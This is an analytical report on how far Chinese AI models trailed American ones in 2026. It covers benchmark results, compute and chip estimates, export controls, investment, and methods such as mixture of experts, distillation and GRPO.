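In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent.

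GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in cybersecurity, where CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

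### The models of summer and autumn 2026

Kimi K3 ranked third in July on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released several newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). scaling01 estimates that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index when it came out, or 2.9 months behind based on the trend lines.

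K3 did much worse in harder tests. In Epoch's first results, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the FrontierMath benchmark of advanced mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. In a separate test of 41 tasks, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20. The testers called these cybersecurity results preliminary.

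Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, tying K3 and beating GLM-5.2 by seven points. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol 61, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3's score ranked it eighth among 181 comparable models in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

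DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth in the September ranking of LiveBench, another collection of benchmarks. It scored 81.1 points against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, summarising Bloomberg Intelligence. Bloomberg's analysts put the gap between China and the US at about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. They had measured it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

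LiveBench scores have a real zero, so percentage comparisons make more sense there than on Arena. But scores near the top of a scale bunch together, so it also helps to compare the points each model lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so by that measure DeepSeek's made about 14 percent more mistakes.

There is less independent evidence on Qwen3.8-Max, mainly the Arena ranking that Zhang reported, in which Qwen trailed only Anthropic's Claude models. IT之家 reported that Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro, released in October, led Agent Arena's list of open models. But it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. K3 had scored 60 before Artificial Analysis changed its method, so the lower score does not mean that K3.1 Pro is weaker. Still, the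 18-point gap on the new version suggests that the narrow gaps of the summer did not last.

Tom's Hardware also warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This forecast appears to be based partly on Epoch's cybersecurity figure for GLM-5.3, which the article presents as a general gap. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag across dozens of tests at six and a half months.

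| Models | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open models, January–May 2026 | Epoch index | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five subjects | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, cybersecurity | About 4 | CAISI |
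| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch index, estimated | 4.4–5.3, or 6.1 by trend | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6, or 2.9 by trend | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch index, cybersecurity | 6–7 | Barry |
| Best Chinese models, late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours |

### Why the tests disagree

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, while by CAISI's it was eight months behind. One explanation is that Chinese developers train their models to do well on public benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on each of the two unpublished benchmarks but by only 7 on SWE-Bench Verified. Epoch's researchers also think open models do worse on private tests, and that their own four-month figure may therefore be too low.

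But the gaps in the CAISI results don't depend only on whether a test was published. V4's widest gap, 39 points, was on the hacking challenges, which are public. Every model that CAISI compared with GLM-5.2 scored at least 95 percent on school mathematics, which is now too easy to separate the models. The difficulty of the tests therefore explains some of what looks like training to the test.

American models also rank differently on PortBench. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, subtle tuning towards benchmarks is standard in the industry, and many companies buy training data for tests where they are behind. Tuning probably inflates the scores of Chinese models more than those of American ones, but nobody has measured how much more.

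The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the 35 test image understanding and another 12 test multi-step work with tools. None covers cybersecurity, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics apart from one based on images. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar emphasis, with 58 percent of its weight on multi-step tasks and short programming problems. Scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which is what most customers care about.

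CAISI's result also depends on how it weighted its benchmarks. It gave each of its five subjects equal weight, but tested V4 on only one current benchmark in cybersecurity and one in abstract reasoning. V4 did badly on both, and together they made up two-fifths of the result. Mathematics, where V4 was nearly level, had three benchmarks that together made up one-fifth.

Testers also decide how long a model may work on each task. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's published results came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. He thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. CAISI controls for differences in token use by giving every model the same token budget on its programming and hacking tasks.

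Testers may also have an interest in the result. CAISI belongs to the department that enforces American limits on chip exports to China, and it has not published PortBench, so outsiders can't check it. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results. It reproduced the developers' own scores on some public tests to check that it was running the models properly. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt in mathematics, which raised scores by 5 to 10 percent. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, has found lags in the same range. Chinese developers have stronger commercial reasons to choose favourable tests, and Interconnects notes that benchmark rankings directly affect their share prices.

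American companies may have stronger models than they release, which would make the real gap wider. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 thinks longer safety testing by American companies could add another month to the gap. Mythos Preview does not affect K3's backward-looking lag, however, because K3 has not come close to matching it. Chinese developers also finish their models before releasing them, and outsiders don't know how long they wait. A lag based on release dates is therefore only a rough measure of the difference in what the two countries' laboratories can build, though it is reasonable for comparing the models the public can use.

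The lag remains under each of these explanations. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed in tests over the past year, even as people in Washington kept describing China as catching up. The 1.2-month lag for K3 was measured in the week of its release, on the index that is easiest to tune models for. The broader tests of 2026 support a lag of about four to eight months, with no clear sign since the summer that it is shrinking.

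### How many Chinese developers are near the top

China has several developers of similar strength. At the end of 2025, four of them were within two points of each other on Epoch's index: DeepSeek (146.5), Alibaba (145.8), Moonshot AI (145.6) and Z.ai (144.6). By late May 2026, Moonshot AI had 151.6, Alibaba 150.2 and Z.ai 149.9. Epoch's margins of error are wider than these differences, so the order within the group is uncertain.

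According to CAISI's reports, the lead among Chinese models changed hands among three companies within nine months. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release and described a "growing depth" in the country's AI industry. DeepSeek V4 Pro became the most capable Chinese model in April 2026. In June, GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in the world, and in July Kimi K3 beat it on cybersecurity.

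At least four of the 13 organisations that train large general-purpose models in China come close to the best Chinese score. The number could be higher, because Epoch's researchers score a model only when it has enough public test results. MiniMax's M1, for example, had no score at the end of 2025. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu might also qualify, but they have no comparable results on the tests that put the four near the top.

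At least as many American companies had stronger models. By late May, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model that scored at least 155 points, more than three points above Moonshot AI's. China's depth was in models just below those of the leading American companies. Kimi K3 reached their May level in July, but by then Anthropic and OpenAI had moved further ahead.

### Image and video generation

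Chinese developers do better in image and video generation, though the evidence is weaker. CAISI and Epoch don't test either, and Moonshot AI's 12 image benchmarks measure how well K3 understands images. The existing rankings rely on votes, which suit images and video better than programming because viewers can judge a picture for themselves.

ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 led Artificial Analysis' video rankings in June 2025, and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 led Arena's ranking of image generators that October. Both results are more than a year old. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk rated video generators from ByteDance and Kuaishou among the best. Neither company is among the four that lead China in language models, so a count based only on language models understates how many Chinese developers can compete internationally.

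## What it takes to train them: chips, money and borrowed work

Chinese developers trained their largest models of 2026 with roughly thirty to eighty times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3, according to outside estimates, though China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and less than a twentieth of America's private AI investment. They saved effort by building on each other's published designs and, American companies allege, by training on the answers of American models.

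### Chips and compute before the export controls

Some Chinese teams were short of compute from the start. Ding and Xiao found that Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α early. Alibaba planned to train PLUG on 128 Nvidia chips for 120 days but cut the run to 35 days, so PLUG was trained with less than an eighth of GPT-3's compute. Inspur, however, trained Yuan 1.0 with slightly more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

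Ding and Xiao read both early stops as signs of limited compute. Huawei had been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, but the US didn't restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole until October 2022, so Alibaba's shortage in 2021 must have had another cause, probably cost.

Sixteen of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's table used Nvidia chips. The table lists three as trained without them and names no chipmaker for the other seven. The three are PanGu-α, BaGuaLu and Zidong Taichu, a Chinese Academy of Sciences model trained on Huawei chips alone. Ding and Xiao's text names ERNIE 3.0 Titan instead of Zidong Taichu, but their table shows that Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan partly on Nvidia chips.

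### The compute behind the models of 2026

Few developers now say how much compute they used, so analysts work it out from the size of the model and the amount of text. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, did this for LongCat-2.0, which Meituan launched in June 2026, by applying the usual rule of thumb to its active parameters:

6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

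Using all 1.6 trillion of LongCat's parameters would have given a figure 33 times as high.

Meituan published its token count, but Moonshot AI has not published one for Kimi K3. Cunningham assumed that K3 was also trained on 35 trillion tokens and got 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than the plain formula gives. The last row of the table makes the same assumption for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. If either company used twice as much text, the estimate for its model would double.

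| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 245 billion | – | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 95 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

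All three recent models were trained with well below 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. The estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because the formula leaves out some of the computation, such as routing tokens between experts.

They also cover only the final run. Developers first train many smaller models to test designs and data, and they adjust the model afterwards. Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of the total compute. If so, Moonshot AI used at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the whole K3 programme and needed a large cluster for many months.

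### Counting China's AI chips

Analysts total different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Peak speed is a crude measure because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25 percent, or five million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold from financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, a method set out in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It then divides the chips among owners using evidence such as companies'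 capital spending.

The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips and any computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers reached this figure from two directions:

- They listed chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up for cases nobody had caught. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.
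- They multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold. This gave a median of about 700,000, against about 530,000 from the diversion cases.

In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. Most of the diversion cases have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

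These figures are reasonably consistent. The 300,000 chips in known cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding 660,000 gives nearly 1.9 million, around 8 or 9 percent of the world total and less than two-fifths of Google's holdings.

Epoch AI's researchers got a similar result with a separate method, tracing chips through customs records. They found that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, as listed in *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs data may also reveal some smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

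A figure from a Chinese industry conference is closer to these numbers than it looks. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites it as 788 exaFLOP/s by June 2025. That is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaFLOP/s, so it equals roughly 790,000 H100s.

### How the export controls bind

Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the fastest AI chips and has by default refused licences for China, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade. After the US tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them too in April 2025. The US allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

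Something similar happened with the H200, a much faster chip that the US agreed to allow into China in December 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued against the decision, estimating that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. But sales had barely begun by the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American rules allow Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia chips for their overseas operations. A company that obeys both governments therefore has almost nowhere to use H200s. Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data centre market.

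Export controls on chipmaking equipment matter as much as those on chips. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Taiwan's TSMC. Chinese factories also make little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

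Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Most are much weaker than Nvidia's, so together they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its total computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei's output has also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch's researchers think Huawei is now using up its stockpile of that memory. For one version of its newer Ascend 950 chip, Huawei seems to have switched to slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity.

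Chinese developers can get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which US rules generally allow, subject to some checks on the customer. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much they rent, so every figure for China's compute may understate what its developers can use.

### Saving compute with mixture of experts

Developers adapt mainly by reducing the computation needed for each token. The clearest example is mixture of experts. Alibaba said at the launch of Qwen3.8-Max that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters but activates only 95 billion of them for each token.

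Each of its 92 layers has 512 parallel blocks, called experts. A small routing network scores the experts and sends each token to the ten highest-scoring ones, and one more expert processes every token. The layer adds up their results and passes the token on to the next layer, which has its own router.

The Qwen team's model card gives enough detail to check the headline numbers. It puts the width of the network at 8,192 and the inner width of each expert at 2,048. If the experts have the usual three grids of weights, then:

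one expert ≈ 3 × 8,192 × 2,048 ≈ 50 million parameters

all experts ≈ 50 million × 512 × 92 ≈ 2.4 trillion

experts used per token ≈ 50 million × 11 × 92 ≈ 51 billion

The other 44 billion or so active parameters are in the parts that every token uses, mainly the attention layers, which let a token use information from the rest of the text. Training a conventional model with 2.4 trillion parameters would take about 25 times as much arithmetic per token.

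The saving does not extend to memory, because every expert must stay loaded in case a token is routed to it. Even at one byte per parameter, the model's parameters alone would fill thirty 80-gigabyte chips. The chips must also send tokens to each other as the routers choose experts. On one large Huawei system, this traffic took 7.6 percent of training time, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

A design that needs more memory and less arithmetic suits Chinese hardware fairly well, because Huawei lags Nvidia less in memory than in speed. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory of Huawei's best chip but up to five times its raw speed.

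Export controls probably encouraged Chinese developers to use mixture of experts, but did not cause them to adopt it. Alibaba built M6-10T a year before the October 2022 controls, and American companies use the design too. There may be little left to gain from making models sparser. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs reports that Meituan found that adding another 135 billion expert parameters to LongCat-2.0 barely improved it. Any given token already leaves about 97 percent of that model unused, as it does with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

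### LongCat-2.0 and training on Chinese chips

Many Chinese models run on Huawei hardware, but they may have been trained on another company's chips. Answering questions is much less demanding than pre-training, the long first stage of training, when chips must constantly exchange updates and one failed machine can hold up thousands of others.

Meituan says it used only Chinese chips to train LongCat-2.0. It called LongCat-2.0 the first trillion-parameter model trained and run on a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster", according to The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. Meituan published the weights on 6 July for free commercial use, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX soon announced that their chips supported the model, but that only means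 people can run it on them.

| Question | What Meituan disclosed | What outsiders have inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips? | Domestic AI chips with less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800 | Huawei's Ascend 910B or 910C |
| How many? | 50,000 or more | – |
| How much training? | More than 35 trillion tokens | About 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| How long did it take? | "Millions of accelerator-hours" | About 33 days, or 40 million chip-hours |
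| How reliably did it run? | No restarts from an earlier saved version, no unrecoverable errors | Chips productive for 40 to 75 percent of the time |

The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of linked chips designed specifically for AI. Cunningham rules out the 910C because it has 128 gigabytes of memory, and settles on the older 910B, which has 64. xyzlabs reports that Chinese commentators favour the 910C because each of its two processors has 64 gigabytes. Either chip would fit if Meituan counted each processor as a chip, in which case a cluster of 50,000 could contain 25,000 910Cs.

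If Meituan used the 910C, the "domestic" chips may include some processors made by TSMC and some memory from South Korea. LongCat-2.0 would then show that Chinese engineers can train a large model on chips designed in China, but not necessarily on chips made entirely there.

Outsiders can't confirm the account, but it is consistent. Cunningham assumed that the chips reached 30 percent of their peak speed, the rate Huawei had reported for its own run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. On that basis, 50,000 Ascend 910B chips could finish the job in about a month. He could not judge the run's efficiency because Meituan did not say how long it took. Two other figures, a 70 percent cut in daily failures and a 1.5-fold gain in chip use, are of little help because xyzlabs attributes them to Meituan and Cunningham to Huawei, and neither gives a baseline.

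LongCat-2.0 is good but not among the best models. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing software, ahead of GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Cunningham places it overall near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

There is little evidence that other developers have trained models on Chinese chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counted only two such models among those it considered that were developed exclusively in China. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* identifies Z.ai as the only notable laboratory whose published documents mention training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The hardware used for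 at least 40 percent of the top models is undisclosed, so the true number could be higher.

Reports on DeepSeek's V4 show how easily the stages of training can be confused. DeepSeek released a preview of the model, tuned for Huawei's chips, in April 2026. Reuters reported that the company had used those chips for some of the training but did not establish which part. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder later told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he thought were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but he found no proof that DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on them.

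Post-training on Huawei chips is better documented. *SLAI T-Rex* describes post-training that updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a Huawei system that links 384 chips into one machine. This work did not test whether the hardware could keep running through weeks of pre-training.

Cunningham estimates that Chinese developers could train a model like Kimi K3 mostly at home with 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for much of a year. The final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 chips of the version best suited to training, compared with roughly five days on the same number of GB300s. Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 chips of that version in 2026, and one such programme would use between a sixth and a third of them. For now, Huawei could therefore supply a few developers on this scale, but not all 13 that train large general-purpose models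 in China.

### Money

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or about 23 times as much in the United States. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* gives a ratio of about 12 to one, probably based on the previous year's data.

Private investment here means outsiders' money going into companies, so it excludes spending from a company's own profits, which funds much of the work at Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also excludes DeepSeek's earlier spending, since the company took no institutional money until July 2026. Cunningham's article mentions a $7 billion supply contract between ByteDance and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, worth more than half of China's recorded private AI investment for 2025.

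The data also leave out the budgets of Google, Meta and Microsoft. Five US companies, including these three, own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, so counting company budgets would probably not narrow the difference by much.

State money is harder to count. King's College London cites a national venture fund of about $138 billion, but the fund also covers chips and quantum computing, and provinces and state-owned companies run many other funds. ChinaTalk reports that the state has put hundreds of billions of dollars into chip hardware and has only begun to support the laboratories that build models. Public money therefore reaches model developers mostly indirectly, through chips and data centres.

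The shortage affects independent start-ups most. Gulf investors have put about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTalk, which also describes Chinese AI companies' stock-market listings as rushed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion. That is around 14 times what Z.ai spent on research in 2025, according to the accounts it published after its listing. The data centre has only 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one.

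Epoch's researchers estimate that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Investors became more generous in 2026. Moonshot AI raised $3.5 billion, seven times what it had raised at the end of 2025, in a round that valued it at $35 billion. That round alone equals more than a quarter of the country's 2025 total.

### Building on other people's designs

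A developer can train a model from scratch, starting from random parameters and its own data, while using a network structure that somebody else published. This is very common, and outsiders can often tell from the weights or the technical paper.

Meituan's LongCat models, for example, build on two methods from DeepSeek. They use multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A language model normally stores a long list of numbers for every earlier token so that it can refer back to them, and this method compresses those lists so that they take much less memory. Meituan later adapted DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token looks back at only a selected few earlier tokens. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes how the team switched partly trained models from the first method to its own version of the second.

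Limited compute also restricted the paper's experiments. The team tested its method against both of DeepSeek's methods on a 69-billion-parameter model, but made only one comparison on the 560-billion-parameter model, citing limited training resources.

Chinese developers borrow from abroad too. The Transformer came from Google, and three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-Max use Gated DeltaNet, a less compute-intensive substitute for attention developed by researchers at MIT and Nvidia.

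Adopting another developer's weights, as 01.AI and Cursor do, saves far more. Neither practice is improper if the licence allows it, but only developers who start from random parameters have shown that they can pre-train a model.

### Distillation

Distillation falls between the two, because the developer trains its own model but uses some text generated by another. Distilling open models is uncontroversial, as when DeepSeek trained versions of Llama on R1's output. The dispute is about closed American models, whose terms of service forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models.

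Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused leading Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, alleging that the developers had used many accounts, some of them disguised, to collect their models' answers for training. Critics replied that American companies had also trained on books and websites without permission, and that distillation is routine across the industry. DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge about R1. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, its researchers said that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages used to train the base model contained some AI-written text.

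Outsiders know little about how much distillation helps. It can hardly replace pre-training, which uses far more text. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each would be 50 billion tokens, about 0.14 percent of the text Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. But a small set of good examples can help a lot in post-training, when a model learns how to work through a problem or use tools. Copying answers at that stage could save a developer months of paying experts and building exercises.

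A developer that depended on distillation would always trail the models it copied, and the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months. But a shortage of chips would produce the same lag, so the lag doesn't prove that Chinese developers depend on distillation. ChinaTalk suggests that distillation makes it fairly cheap to build an "also-ran" model. That seems sensible, since distillation would help a weak developer catch up more than it would help a strong one take the lead.

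### Chinese methods that others use

Methods also travel from China. The most widely used is probably group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1. It is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the training then favours answers that beat the group's average:

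advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct and score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO saves memory and computing because it compares answers within the group, whereas older methods usually needed a second large network to predict how well an answer would score. Developers outside China soon adopted GRPO, and it became a standard option in open training software.

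Some of China's engineering work has also spread. DeepSeek published DeepEP, software that speeds up the traffic between chips in mixture-of-experts models, and Nvidia has since extended it into its own version, Hybrid-EP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Hybrid-EP among its references, though a reference is weak evidence of use. Nvidia's decision to build on DeepSeek's code is stronger evidence that the work has spread, because the company has plenty of engineers of its own.
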